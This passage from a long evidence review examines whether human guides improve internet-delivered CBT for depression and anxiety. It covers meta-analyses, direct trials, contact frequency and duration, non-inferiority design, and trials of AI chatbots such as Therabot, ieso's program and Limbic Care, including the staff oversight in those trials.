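Werntz and colleagues reviewed 31 meta-analyses covering depression, anxiety, stress and post-traumatic stress. Of 45 comparisons between programs with and without human support, 22 significantly favoured support, four significantly favoured programs without it, and 19 showed no clear difference. Here too, the benefit seemed more reliable for people with worse symptoms, but it followed no clear pattern by type of problem. Many of the meta-analyses were of low quality, and many, like the two large networks, relied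 on comparisons across separate trials.

### Why indirect comparisons can mislead

An indirect comparison credits the guide with the whole gap between guided and self-guided trials. But those trials also differ in other ways.

One difference is the control group. In their meta-analysis of 56 depression trials, Krieger and colleagues found that programs looked about 0.24 better against a waiting list than against usual treatment, with human contact held constant. That gap is about as large as most of the claimed effects of a guide. The 2026 network meta-analysis treated waiting lists and usual care as separate controls, but "usual care" covers a wide range. Krieger and colleagues classed 23 trials as using it, and in four of those the control group received nothing the reviewers could count as treatment. If trials of guided programs use such weak controls more often, the programs will look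 more effective than they are.

Guided and unguided treatments may also recruit different people. One of the larger trials in Karyotaki and colleagues' analysis, with 1,013 participants, gave a guide only to people with a PHQ-9 score above 9 and left those with milder symptoms to work alone. Each group had its own controls, so the trial gives a fair estimate of each treatment against usual care. Subtracting one estimate from the other, however, would compare guidance for people with more severe symptoms with self-help for people with milder ones. Karyotaki and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the trial in two, and they could adjust for starting scores because they had individual patient records. Reviewers who have only published averages can't make that adjustment for each person.

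Guided and self-guided trials may also screen applicants differently. A guided trial may give every applicant a diagnostic interview while a self-guided trial enrolls people online, so the guided group gets more human attention before treatment as well as during it. In the 2026 network meta-analysis, no support level differed significantly from another among trials with initial human contact.

The estimated benefit of human guidance can depend heavily on the method used to measure it. *Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages*, a trial of a program for loneliness, cites two earlier meta-analyses. In the one on depression, guided programs had an effect of 0.63 and unguided programs 0.34, an apparent advantage of 0.29 for guidance. The other pooled the advantage of human guidance over automated messages and put it at 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19).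 The first estimate is nearly three times the second, but the two meta-analyses did not cover identical programs or conditions, and automated messages may themselves do some good.

The 2026 network meta-analysis found similar ages, proportions of women and starting severity across its comparisons, but characteristics the trials did not report could still have differed. No trial in the network compared full coaching with therapeutic support or with no support, so the estimates for those pairs are entirely indirect. Pooling the trials that directly compared other pairs of support levels showed no significant differences.

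### The same program with and without a guide

Randomising people to a guided or unguided version of the same program removes most of these problems, because both groups see the same lessons, pass the same screening and come from the same pool of recruits. Few reviews cover such trials. *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for affective disorders, anxiety disorders and somatic conditions*, an umbrella review of earlier meta-analyses, found only one meta-analysis that compared guided and unguided iCBT directly, and it concerned anxiety.

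Oey, McDonald and colleagues, in *Guided versus Self-Guided Internet Delivered Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, pooled 11 trials that directly compared the two treatments, with 1,414 participants. All had been diagnosed with an anxiety disorder or a related condition such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. Guided treatment was more effective by 0.16 (0.03 to 0.28). If 40 of every 100 self-guided users responded, about 46 of every 100 guided users would.

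Of the 13 comparisons in the trials, three were significant, and all three favoured guidance. Two came from Australian trials for social anxiety, with effects of 0.64 and 0.40. The third, with an effect of 0.53, came from a Romanian trial for panic disorder in which therapists met users by video. The largest trial, which treated 338 Australians with generalised anxiety, found almost no difference (0.04), and another Australian trial for panic disorder favoured the self-guided version, though not significantly. The advantage of guidance was about the same whether the self-guided program sent automatic reminders (0.16) or not (0.15).

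Participants in these trials knew whether they had a guide and usually rated their own symptoms, so gratitude or expectation may have exaggerated the benefit of guidance. But every participant, including those who then worked alone, had contact with a therapist during screening, which may have reduced the difference between the groups. The difference might be larger at a company that lets people sign up without speaking to anyone.

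Trials that directly compare guided and unguided programs for depression are no more favourable to guidance. Karyotaki and colleagues pooled five, in which guided users scored 0.6 points better on the PHQ-9, with an interval from 1.6 points better to 0.3 points worse. The largest, with 1,089 participants, compared iCBT alone with iCBT plus partly standardised email feedback from psychologists. *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Depressive Disorders*, which describes a later trial, reports that the larger trial found no significant difference on any outcome. The later trial also found its guided and unguided versions about equally effective, but unguided users could still contact a therapist with questions that were not about the content, so the two versions differed less than their labels suggest. Krieger and colleagues describe one exception, a trial in which Bur and colleagues varied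 several features of a depression program independently of one another and found that guidance improved the outcome.

In a trial of a program against rumination, the habit of going over the same negative thoughts, the guides were clinicians trained in this specific therapy and supervised by its developer. The unguided version gave automatic feedback on common questions about the exercises. *A systematic review of the effects of rumination-focused cognitive behavioral therapy* reports that the risk of depression was 34% lower with the guided version and 36% lower with the unguided version than with usual care. Neither reduction was statistically significant, so the trial shows no sign that expert guides helped but cannot rule it out.

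*Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry* describes a trial that compared the guided and unguided versions of a program only with a waiting list. Both versions reduced anxiety by a large amount, but only the guided one also significantly improved insomnia and depression. This does not show that the guide made the difference, because two nearly equal effects can fall on either side of the threshold for significance. The estimated effect on worry was about twice as large with a guide, which suggests that guidance may help. The researchers would have to test the guided group against the unguided one to establish the guide's effect.

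The clearest short-term result in favour of guides comes from a trial of 1,319 students at seven universities in Colombia and Mexico. Benjet, Albor and colleagues (2023), in *Internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy versus treatment as usual for anxiety and depression*, randomised students to guided iCBT, self-guided iCBT or the help their university normally offered. Both online groups used a culturally adapted version of SilverCloud, the program in Watkins and colleagues' British trial. In the guided group, coaches with a psychology degree also sent weekly written feedback for eight weeks. Students counted as in remission only if they scored 4 or less on both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7.

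After three months, 50.3% of the guided students were in remission, compared with 37.2% of the self-guided students and 39.0% of those receiving usual help. The coaches' written messages seem to explain why the guided program worked, since the self-guided program did no better than a referral. The gap between guided and self-guided students corresponds to a g of about 0.33, twice the average that Oey and colleagues found.

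In *A precision treatment model for internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy*, Benjet, Hani Zainal and colleagues (2023) used machine learning on the students' initial questionnaires to predict which students would do better with a coach and which without one. For 71.5% of the students with depression, the predicted chance of recovering from it was clearly higher with a coach (61.5%) than without one (44.3%). For the rest, it was higher without a coach (54.4%) than with one (39.8%), but that difference was not statistically significant. A university that used the model to save coaches' time would therefore be relying on a pattern that might not appear in its next group of students.

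### After the guide has gone

At 12 months the Latin American results had reversed. Benjet, Zainal and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Predicted Compliance With a Web-Based Intervention*, found 38.9% of the self-guided students in remission, against 33.0% of the guided students and 32.5% of those who had received usual help. The reversal came almost entirely from the guided students, whose remission rate had fallen by a third since the third month, while the self-guided rate had hardly changed.

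The researchers suggest that self-guided students kept using the program, while guided students stopped when the messages ended. In the first 12 weeks, guided students spent an average of 12.5 minutes a week logged on and self-guided students 5.9. Over the remaining 40 weeks, guided students averaged 0.2 minutes a week and self-guided students 0.4, or about eight and 16 minutes in total. An extra eight minutes is very little to explain a six-percentage-point difference in remission. Perhaps students who had learned to manage alone kept practising offline, which login records would not show.

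Benjet and colleagues then used the initial questionnaires to predict which students would keep using the self-guided program. Its long-term advantage appeared only among the 40% with the highest predicted use, of whom 45.1% were in remission at 12 months, compared with 35.8% of similar students who had been given a guide. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the prediction explained only about 5% of the variation in actual use. Around a third of all students did not answer the 12-month questionnaire, and the researchers' statistical adjustment cannot fully make up for the missing answers. It is therefore too early to conclude that guides harm students in the long run.

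It is much better established that the guide's advantage fades. In Karyotaki and colleagues' data, the difference between guided and self-guided users shrank from 0.8 PHQ-9 points after treatment to 0.1 at six months and zero at 12 months. Here too, the guided users lost ground. Their lead over usual treatment fell from 1.7 points to 1.1 and then 0.5, while the self-guided users' lead went from 0.9 to 1.0 to 0.6. Only eight trials contributed data at each later date, though they included more than 3,700 people. In Oey and colleagues' anxiety trials, guided treatment was ahead by 0.13 at the last follow-up, between six months and two years after treatment, and the interval included zero. Correcting for trials that may have gone unpublished reduced the estimate to zero.

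*Do the effects of internet-delivered cognitive-behavioral therapy (i-CBT) last ...* (2024) is the largest study of lasting effects, with 154 trials and 45,335 participants followed for at least 12 months. In guided treatment, 52.3% of people had recovered, responded or reliably improved, compared with 38.6% in the control groups, which were a mixture of usual treatment, active controls and waiting lists. Too few self-guided trials reported such rates for the researchers to pool them. On other measures, where there were enough trials to compare guided with self-guided treatment, they found no significant difference.

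In the 58 trials in the 2026 network that followed people for three to 12 months, therapeutic support still ranked first, with an effect of 0.33 against care as usual. Technical support, which had ranked last at the end of treatment, came second at 0.23 (0.01 to 0.45). The researchers suggest that people with only technical help may struggle at first and later develop their own ways of coping. The change in ranking may equally reflect the different, smaller set of trials that reported long-term results. Therapeutic support was significantly better than support on demand, by 0.26, but no other difference between levels of support was significant.

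A temporary advantage still has some value. If a guide helps Ines recover in March instead of September, she has six better months, even if her questionnaire scores the following spring are similar to those of someone who worked alone. For a student, those months might include exams. Few trials measure symptoms often enough between the end of treatment and the final follow-up to show how long the advantage lasts.

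### A trial that could settle the question

Most direct trials have been too small to detect an effect of the size in dispute. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 ÷ g² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of g. Detecting the gap of 0.12 between therapeutic and automated support would therefore take roughly 1,100 people per group. The student trial had about 440 per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.19 if nobody had dropped out. Several trials in Oey and colleagues' review had about 30 per group, and a null result from a trial that small is almost no evidence about whether guides help.

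The Appalachian Mind Health Initiative, a trial of about the right size, should report before long. CenterWatch's *Appalachian Mind Health Initiative* gives July 2026 as the estimated completion date. The trial set out to enrol 3,360 primary care patients with depression who were starting antidepressants. A third receive medication alone, a third receive medication with self-guided iCBT, and a third receive medication with guided iCBT. All complete questionnaires at eight points over a year. Because everyone takes medication and has seen a doctor, the trial will show what a guide adds to existing care, but not how iCBT works for someone who downloads it and never speaks to anyone.

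For those users, researchers would need to randomise people to guided, automated or no support without interviewing them first. The trial should include enough people with PHQ-9 scores of 15 or more to analyse them separately, since they seem to have the most to gain from a guide. It should also track symptoms every few weeks for a year. The automated version should use current software, because the searches for the 2026 network ended on 1 January 2025.

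The researchers should decide in advance how large a benefit would justify a guide's time. Suppose they chose a g of 0.2, about one point on the PHQ-9. If the interval for the guide's advantage stayed entirely below 0.2 throughout the year, even among the more severely depressed, symptoms alone would give little reason to provide guides. If it stayed entirely above 0.2 for several months in that group, a service that offered those people only software would be withholding a useful treatment. An interval from zero to 0.4 would leave the question still unresolved.

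## How much contact, when, and from whom

A service that employs guides has to decide how often they contact users, for how many weeks, whether they wait for users to write first, and what training the guides need. Researchers have tested each of these choices in randomised trials, usually keeping the lessons the same. Most of these trials found little difference in symptoms, but many were too small to rule out a difference as large as the entire benefit of having a guide.

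### How often a guide makes contact

*Understanding Client Difficulties in Transdiagnostic Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behaviour Therapy* (Peynenburg, Wilhelms and colleagues, 2022) describes a Canadian trial from 2019 that tested how often therapists should contact clients. Heather Hadjistavropoulos and her team at the University of Regina randomised clients to one or two emails a week from a therapist. Everyone took the same five lessons on depression and anxiety over eight weeks. Therapists were meant to spend 15 minutes on each email, so the second weekly email doubled the planned time per client from two hours to four. Depression improved by 0.69 to 0.78 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.82 to 0.91, and the gains lasted to 24 weeks on both schedules.

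Perhaps therapists had little to respond to in a second weekly email. In an earlier analysis of clients' messages that Peynenburg and colleagues cite, most clients asked fewer than two questions over the eight weeks. Therapists on both schedules could also write at greater length, or phone a client whose symptoms rose or who had not logged in for a week. Because both schedules allowed this extra help, the trial does not show that one email a week would be enough without it.

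Phone calls may help in ways that more emails do not. In *Scheduled telephone support in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for depression*, Pihlaja, Lipsanen and colleagues (2026) studied 101 patients at Helsinki University Hospital who received written support from a therapist. Half also got a 15-minute call every week. Within six months, 73% of the patients with calls completed the program, compared with 40% of the others. Scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, which runs from 0 to 63, fell by 6.7 points with calls and 5.0 without, but this difference was not statistically significant.

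The same team had already tested the calls with 100 patients who had waited at least two weeks to start treatment, which the researchers considered a warning sign for dropout. Scores fell by 3.6 points with calls and 1.1 without, a barely significant difference. The calls added 2.6 points of improvement in this trial and 1.7 in the other, and when the researchers combined the trials, patients with calls improved significantly more. Pihlaja and colleagues conclude that services should reserve calls for patients at risk of dropping out, but the effects in the two trials are too similar to be more than weak evidence that only those patients benefit.

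Even the combined result may overstate the benefit of the calls, because the researchers used each dropout's last recorded score as the final one. Any improvement after leaving did not count, which favours the group that stayed longer.

### How long support continues

Some patients in online treatment ask for more time. *A randomized factorial trial of internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy* (Hadjistavropoulos, Peynenburg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether extra time helps, with 434 patients on the same eight-week course. Half could request four more weeks of weekly therapist support. Half, assigned independently of the first option, could take a booster lesson 16 weeks after enrolment, with two weeks of access to their therapist.

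By week 26, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 54% among patients who could request an extension and 56% among those who could not. They had fallen by 57% among patients offered the booster and 53% among those not offered it. Neither difference was significant. Therapists spent an average of 109 minutes on each patient in the standard course, 121 with the booster option, 126 with the extension option and 140 with both. The therapists remarked that patients with both options could need as many as 15 contacts instead of eight, "without any clear benefits to patients".

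This is weaker evidence against longer support than it seems, because many patients did not want an extension. Of the 216 who were eligible for one, 103 requested it, and 36 of those never wrote to their therapist during the extra weeks. The trial was designed to detect an average difference of 0.25. If an extension helps only the people who request it, it would have to improve their symptoms by about 0.52 to produce that average. The trial could easily have missed a smaller but still worthwhile benefit.

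The extension and the booster attracted different patients. Those who requested an extension were more likely to have taken psychiatric medication, reported more disability, and had put less effort into some lessons. After the standard eight weeks, 37% of them still had depression or anxiety scores in the clinical range, compared with 20% of those who declined. The booster mostly attracted patients with milder symptoms who had worked harder on the lessons. A clinic that wants its extra hours to reach people who are still unwell should probably offer that time before the course ends rather than two months afterwards.

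### Who makes the first move

Support on demand saves time mainly because people rarely ask for it. The 2026 network meta-analysis included seven trials of this format, but only one reported how many people used the support. In that trial, 7% of participants contacted the helpline.

In *Scheduled Support Versus Support on Demand in Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Käll, Olsson Lynch and colleagues (2023) randomised 99 Swedish adults with social anxiety disorder, an intense fear of other people's judgement, to scheduled support or support on demand. Both groups worked through nine weekly modules. In the scheduled group, each person's own clinician sent feedback on a fixed day every week. People in the on-demand group could message whichever clinician was on duty. They sent an average of less than one message each over the whole treatment, and nobody sent more than four. Clinicians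 spent 14 minutes a week on each person in the scheduled group and 0.6 minutes in the on-demand group.

Social anxiety scores, on a scale from 0 to 144, fell by 21 points with scheduled support and 22 with support on demand. The estimated difference in improvement was 0.02 (−0.37 to 0.43), very slightly in favour of support on demand, which the researchers had expected to work less well. The trial ran in 2009, but its results stayed unpublished for 14 years.

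By chance, the on-demand group began about 11 points higher on social anxiety than the scheduled group and also reported more depression and a lower quality of life. Käll and colleagues compared changes over time instead of final scores, but this does not fully correct for the imbalance, because people with higher scores also tended to improve faster. Based on the strength of that tendency in their statistical model, starting 11 points higher would predict about six points of extra improvement over nine weeks. The on-demand group improved by only about one point more, so the imbalance could be hiding an advantage for scheduled support of around five points, or 0.2 standard deviations.

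People with scheduled support also completed more modules (7.1 of nine, against 5.8 with on-demand support) and were more likely to answer the final questionnaires. In the on-demand group, those who completed more modules improved more, but this pattern did not appear in the scheduled group. Perhaps people without a weekly appointment depend more on their own persistence. Or those who were getting better may have found it easier to carry on.

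Other trials support this finding. Käll and colleagues cite two by Hadjistavropoulos's team that compared optional with weekly therapist support for depression and anxiety in routine care. Results and satisfaction were similar. A trial for chronic pain also found no significant difference. In a small trial for generalised anxiety, symptoms improved about equally, but participants preferred scheduled support.

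Optional support at the Regina clinic still takes some of a therapist's time every week. *Examining the Utility of a Sleep Resource*, a study of patients there, reports that therapists read every patient's weekly questionnaires and contact those whose safety worries them, even if the patient has never written. Patients with milder symptoms automatically get optional support, while the others choose their format. Because the patients in each format differ from the start, the clinic's everyday results cannot show which format works better.

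### Clinicians and other guides

Leung, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Nonclinician Guidance on Effectiveness and Process Outcomes*, reviewed 13 trials in which the guides were research assistants, peers or other laypeople. Three of the trials also had a group with clinicians as guides. Nickolai Titov and colleagues ran the one for depression, and the other two treated generalised anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Lower scores are better:

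| Trial | Final score with a clinician | Final score with a non-clinician | Final score in the third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (127 people) | 14.6 | 15.3 | 26.2 (waiting for treatment) |
| Generalised anxiety (145 people) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 11.3 (waiting for treatment) |
| OCD (87 people) | 15.3 | 15.6 | 16.3 (same program, no guide) |

Each trial used a different scale, so scores are comparable only within a row. In the depression trial, 80% of people completed all the modules, whether their guide was a clinician or a non-clinician. In the anxiety trial, 80% finished with a non-clinician and 74% with a clinician.

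Leung and colleagues pooled the three trials and found an advantage for clinicians of 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17). That interval is very narrow for a comparison of 124 people with 119 others. It matches the result of applying the Knapp–Hartung method to the scores in the table. This method estimates uncertainty from how much the trials disagree, and these three happened to agree closely. A standard calculation based on the number of people gives roughly −0.17 to 0.33. The trials make a large advantage for clinicians unlikely, but they don't rule out one big enough to matter.

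Leung and colleagues also counted graduate students in mental health fields as clinicians. The trials are therefore better evidence on whether a guide needs a professional background than on whether an experienced therapist does better than a beginner.

Across six trials, guidance from a non-clinician was 0.17 better than no guidance. That is close to the 0.16 that Oey and colleagues found for guidance in general, which fits the idea that a guide does not need clinical training to be useful. However, three-quarters of the people in the six trials came from a single trial of support for quitting smoking. In that trial, 14% of participants with a guide had stopped smoking, compared with 11% of those without one. There is much less evidence for depression or anxiety alone.

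### What "no significant difference" can show

*Man vs. machine* (Koelen, Vonk and colleagues, 2022) combined 31 trials, with 6,215 people in total, that directly compared different kinds of online guidance for mental disorders. Besides estimating the small advantage of human guidance over automated messages, it compared more intensive human guidance with a basic form. Regular contact did not reduce symptoms significantly more than optional contact, but it did improve adherence (odds ratio 1.89). If 50 of every 100 people completed a program with optional contact, about 65 would do so with regular contact. Guides with higher qualifications did not get better results.

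Käll and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was too small to settle whether optional contact treats symptoms as well as scheduled support, and they describe it as a proof of concept. Small trials usually find no significant difference whether or not one exists, so the confidence interval is more informative. In this trial it extends to an advantage of 0.37 for scheduled support, more than twice the 0.16 that a guide adds on average. Support on demand could therefore have lost the guide's entire benefit and still produced a similar result.

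To show that a cheaper format is good enough, researchers need a non-inferiority trial. Before it starts, they choose a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept. They can then declare the cheaper format non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval lies above that loss:

lower limit of (benefit of cheaper format − benefit of standard format) > −margin

If the two formats are in fact equally good, the usual rule of thumb for sample size applies, with the margin in place of g. A margin of 0.2 would require 400 people per group. But a guide adds only 0.16 on average, so support on demand could pass that test even if it lost all of the guide's benefit. Preserving half of that benefit would require a margin of 0.08 and 2,500 people per group. Käll and colleagues had about 50 per group.

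Researchers also have to run a non-inferiority trial more carefully than an ordinary one. If guides forget to write or many participants drop out, the two groups become more alike. In an ordinary trial this makes it harder to show that a treatment works, but in a non-inferiority trial it makes a poor substitute look acceptable. Researchers should therefore record how often guides made contact, and check the result again among only the people who received the support they were meant to get.

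### Whether a first conversation can replace later support

The 2026 network meta-analysis suggests that a brief conversation at the start may reduce the need for intensive support later, which could be a much larger saving. In the 104 trials where participants had some human contact before treatment, usually a screening or diagnostic interview, symptoms and study dropout did not differ significantly between support levels. In the 38 trials without such contact, therapeutic support outperformed the other formats by 0.32 to 0.68. Full coaching and no support also outperformed technical support, by 0.37 and 0.32 respectively.

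If so, Ines's coach could interview her once and skip the weekly calls. Another explanation is that interviews change who enters a trial. An interviewer turns away people the program does not suit, and people who never answer the phone do not enter. Those who remain may manage well with little help, while a trial that admits anyone may include more people who need a therapist to adapt the treatment.

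The effects of the highest- and lowest-ranked support levels give some reason to doubt that the conversation itself does the work:

| Support level | Effect with contact before treatment | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic support | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.53) | 0.71 (0.40 to 1.01) |
| Technical support | 0.19 (−0.04 to 0.43) | 0.02 (−0.27 to 0.31) |

The gap between therapeutic and technical support is narrower in trials with a first conversation, but about two-thirds of the narrowing comes from therapeutic support looking worse. Technical support looks only somewhat better, when it should look much better if the conversation made up for missing support later. Therapeutic support may look worse partly because trials usually interview people before randomising them, so the control group has the conversation too. To explain the whole drop, a single interview would have to help the control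 group by about 0.3, roughly what full coaching achieves over a whole course. Differences between the two sets of trials seem a likelier cause, and chance may also have played a part, since one set has only 38 trials.

Krieger and colleagues found more support for early contact. In their 56 trials, programs with no human contact had an effect of 0.22. The effect was 0.48 with an interview beforehand, 0.47 with guidance during treatment, and 0.57 with both. One interview therefore appears to help as much as weeks of guidance, but none of the trials randomised people to different amounts of contact, and the interview could have raised the effect by screening out unsuitable applicants. Krieger and colleagues consider both this explanation and the possibility that an interview makes the service seem more professional and trustworthy.

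Researchers can separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of screening by interviewing a random half of the participants and admitting everyone, whatever the result. Boettcher, Berger and Renneberg (2012), in *Does a Pre-Treatment Diagnostic Interview Affect the Outcome of Internet-Based Self-Help*, did this with 109 people who then used a self-guided program for social anxiety. The phone interviews lasted 47 minutes on average. Seven of the 53 people interviewed did not have social anxiety disorder, and a trial that used the interview for screening would have excluded them.

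Social anxiety improved slightly more in the interviewed group, by 0.21 to 0.26 at the end of treatment, but the difference was not significant. Depression and general distress improved significantly more in that group. Interviewed participants also spent an average of 8.7 hours in the program, twice as long as the others, though both groups completed about the same number of sessions. The researchers left out four people they could not reach for an interview, while similar people would have remained in the other group, so the comparison was imperfect. Still, the results suggest that the interview itself may help.

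The evidence against replacing guidance with an interview comes from a larger trial of self-help for depression. *Optimizing the Context of Support to Improve Outcomes of Internet-Based Self-help* (Bur, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan to vary interviews, guidance and two kinds of automated support independently. According to a later analysis of the trial, *Treatment expectations and depressive symptoms in an internet-based intervention for depression*, the researchers decided who was eligible before assigning anyone to an interview. The interviews therefore could not affect who took part.

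The trial enrolled 316 adults with PHQ-9 scores from 5 to 14. Guidance reduced depression by a further 0.15 by the end of treatment, but this advantage had disappeared by the follow-up. Interviews had no effect on symptoms or adherence. People who had an interview but no guidance did worst of the four groups. They should have done nearly as well as guided users if one conversation could replace later support. Krieger and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt let down when contact stopped.

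Krieger and colleagues also describe a trial of online treatment for alcohol problems that found no benefit from an interview either, but every participant in that trial had some human contact. The randomised trials give little support to the idea that a service can hold one conversation and then withdraw its guides. They do not rule this out for severely depressed people, whom Bur and colleagues excluded. An interview may still be worthwhile for finding people who need different treatment.

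### Where extra contact stops helping

For the average user, the benefit of more contact seems to level off at about one short message or call a week. Therapists in the standard Regina course spent 109 minutes per patient over eight weeks, just under 14 minutes a week, which is almost exactly what Swedish clinicians spent on scheduled support. Doubling the number of emails, offering four more weeks, or using more qualified guides did not measurably improve symptoms.

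We can be fairly confident that doubling routine contact would not produce a large average gain in a clinic like Regina's. Its patients had a brief phone interview before starting, and even those on the standard course spoke to their therapist by phone 1.3 times on average. A company that copied only the weekly email would offer less than these trials tested.

The effect of less than one contact a week is much less clear. The benefit might level off below that amount, since people with support on demand improved about as much with less than a minute of a clinician's time a week. But the best evidence for this is a trial with 99 people and unequal groups. The lower adherence with optional contact is a reason for caution, although it has not so far led to a clear difference in symptoms.

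How a guide uses the time may matter more than how long the contact lasts. Therapeutic support did better than minimal coaching in the 2026 network, which fits this idea, but "minimal coaching" there could mean a ten-minute call every week or as little as two brief calls in the whole program. A fair test would give all users the same amount of time with a guide and randomise whether the guide only encourages them or also helps them with the exercises.

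The benefit of more contact may also level off at a higher amount for people with severe depression, who seem to gain the most from having a guide. The Regina trial of longer support excluded people at high risk of suicide, and few of the results on frequency and duration are broken down by severity. Until a large trial compares different amounts of contact in these patients, services have little basis for giving them only the amount that suits the average user.

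## Trials of AI chatbots, and what staff did in them

If a short weekly message provides most of a guide's benefit, software might be able to write it. Automatic messages do almost as well as human guides in conventional programs, and newer chatbots can answer each user individually. Chatbots have reduced symptoms in several trials, mainly when the comparison group was waiting for treatment. But in most of those trials, staff also interviewed, called or monitored the users, so the results show the combined effect of the software and the staff.

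### Automated guidance in conventional programs

Koelen and colleagues found an advantage of 0.11 for human over automated guidance, which is small. If 40 of every 100 users responded to treatment with automated messages, about 44 would respond with a human guide.

A program that sends ready-made messages cannot find out why a user skipped a planned walk. The small gap may therefore mean either that users mostly need encouragement, which is easy to automate, or that the guides in these trials did little more than encourage people.

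A generative chatbot could ask Ines about the walk and help her plan another. That might close the remaining gap, unless users need to feel accountable to a real person. A direct test would give everyone the same lessons and randomly assign each person to a chatbot or a human guide. The main chatbot trials have instead compared chatbots with waiting lists, workbooks or quite different kinds of therapy.

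### Staff who read every reply

Therabot, the Dartmouth chatbot, had the most closely watched trial. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues recruited 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks with daily prompts, then let them continue without prompts for another four weeks. The other 104 were put on a waiting list.

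After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is larger than the 2.59 that Watkins and colleagues regarded as clinically important. Dividing it by the spread of the changes gives an effect size of about 0.58. After eight weeks the difference was 3.7 points. The researchers also reported large effects on anxiety (0.84, interval 0.38 to 1.30) and on concerns about weight (0.82, interval 0.26 to 1.37), although both intervals were wide.

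Trained staff read every reply that Therabot sent, though nobody acted as a guide in the usual sense. Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. Staff contacted participants 13 times to correct inappropriate replies and stepped in another 15 times because of safety concerns.

Accounts differ on when staff read the replies. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reported that a person reviewed each message before the participant saw it, which would make Therabot more like a drafting tool for a human therapist. The Mental Elf interpreted the published paper as saying that staff checked the replies afterwards. The second account is more plausible, because staff would not need to contact participants about replies they had already stopped. Dartmouth's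 *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that use rose at times such as the middle of the night, when approving every message by hand would have caused long delays.

Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so Therabot probably sent around 27,000 replies. Thirteen corrections would be about one for every 2,100 replies, which looks like a very low error rate, but it is also one for every eight users. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the replies would most likely have missed all 13.

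Jacobson warned that the trial did not validate the many commercial therapy chatbots on sale. He thought most of their makers do not train their models on evidence-based practice and probably do not employ trained researchers to monitor conversations.

### Clinicians and coordinators around a chatbot

ieso, a British company that provides typed therapy to National Health Service (NHS) patients, built a support service around its chatbot. Palmer, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health*, tested it with 299 adults whose main problem was generalised anxiety. The program has six modules, and participants had up to nine weeks to finish them. The software uses AI to interpret what people type but mostly replies with text that clinicians wrote in advance. It generates its own wording only in specific places, so it is closer to a rule-based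 chatbot than Therabot is.

Each participant first had a typed assessment with a qualified clinician, who turned away people with more severe depression or a significant risk of harm. Research coordinators then called everyone every two weeks and sent reminders to those who fell behind. If a call or a questionnaire score raised a concern, a clinician reviewed the case and contacted the participant if necessary. Participants could ask to see a clinician at any point, and the service offered everyone a final appointment.

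Clinicians spent an average of 97 minutes in sessions with each participant, almost all of it before or after treatment. The first assessment took 66 minutes on average, and final appointments, which 173 people attended, added about 25 minutes per participant. The 47 review appointments during treatment added only five minutes per participant. Coordinators therefore provided most of the human contact during treatment, and the 97 minutes do not include their calls.

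Palmer and colleagues matched participants with past NHS patients of similar age, symptoms and physical health, rather than using a randomised control group. Across all 299 participants, GAD-7 scores fell by 5.4 points. They fell by 1.9 points among patients waiting for treatment, 6.0 among those who had face-to-face CBT and 6.6 among those who had typed CBT with a therapist.

The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 1.8 points to judge whether the program was as good as a therapist. Face-to-face therapy had an advantage of 0.6 points over the program, and the whole interval (−0.2 to 1.4) was within the margin. Typed therapy had an advantage of 1.2 points, but its interval (0.4 to 2.0) extended beyond the margin. Palmer and colleagues describe this second result as approaching significance for non-inferiority, but the interval excludes zero, so patients whose therapist typed to them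 improved significantly more than those who used the program.

The non-inferiority margin was also generous. Face-to-face patients improved by about 4.1 points more than waiting patients, so a program could fall short of that benefit by over two-fifths and still count as non-inferior. Among the 169 participants who completed the final questionnaires and at least half of the program, it was non-inferior to both kinds of therapy, but people who persist with a program tend to be those it suits.

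Matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences. Participants had agreed to try a digital program and could earn up to £60 in vouchers, partly for completing modules. The comparison patients had come for ordinary treatment, those in the face-to-face group between 2017 and 2021. ieso also employed 18 of the paper's 20 authors. *Correction* (Palmer and Marshall, January 2026) only added one author's degree to the paper.

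Palmer and colleagues recorded no serious adverse events (death or a serious decline in health). Ten software faults affected seven participants. Most were technical problems or failures to understand what someone had typed, and the team offered an appointment each time. Clinicians also withdrew ten participants after talking to them and finding that they did not meet the entry criteria or that the program did not suit them. Without staff, those ten would presumably have continued an unsuitable treatment until they gave up.

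### A chatbot with almost no staff

Users of Limbic Care, a generative chatbot app, had far less human support. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) randomised 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to the app or to a digital workbook for six weeks in 2024. Both had the same CBT exercises, but the app presented them through conversation and also let users talk freely about their feelings.

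Participants joined through an online research platform, and automatic questionnaires determined who was eligible. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidance or reminders, apart from a weekly survey. An automatic filter checked users' messages and the app's replies, and redirected users to crisis services if it detected signs of danger. Each week, clinical researchers read what participants had written about any new health problems to see whether anyone needed a referral to crisis support, and nobody did.

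App users spent an average of 61 minutes in the program, compared with 16 for workbook users, but their symptoms did not improve more. PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points in both groups. GAD-7 scores fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook, and the rate of improvement did not differ significantly. About 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported an adverse event, none of them serious.

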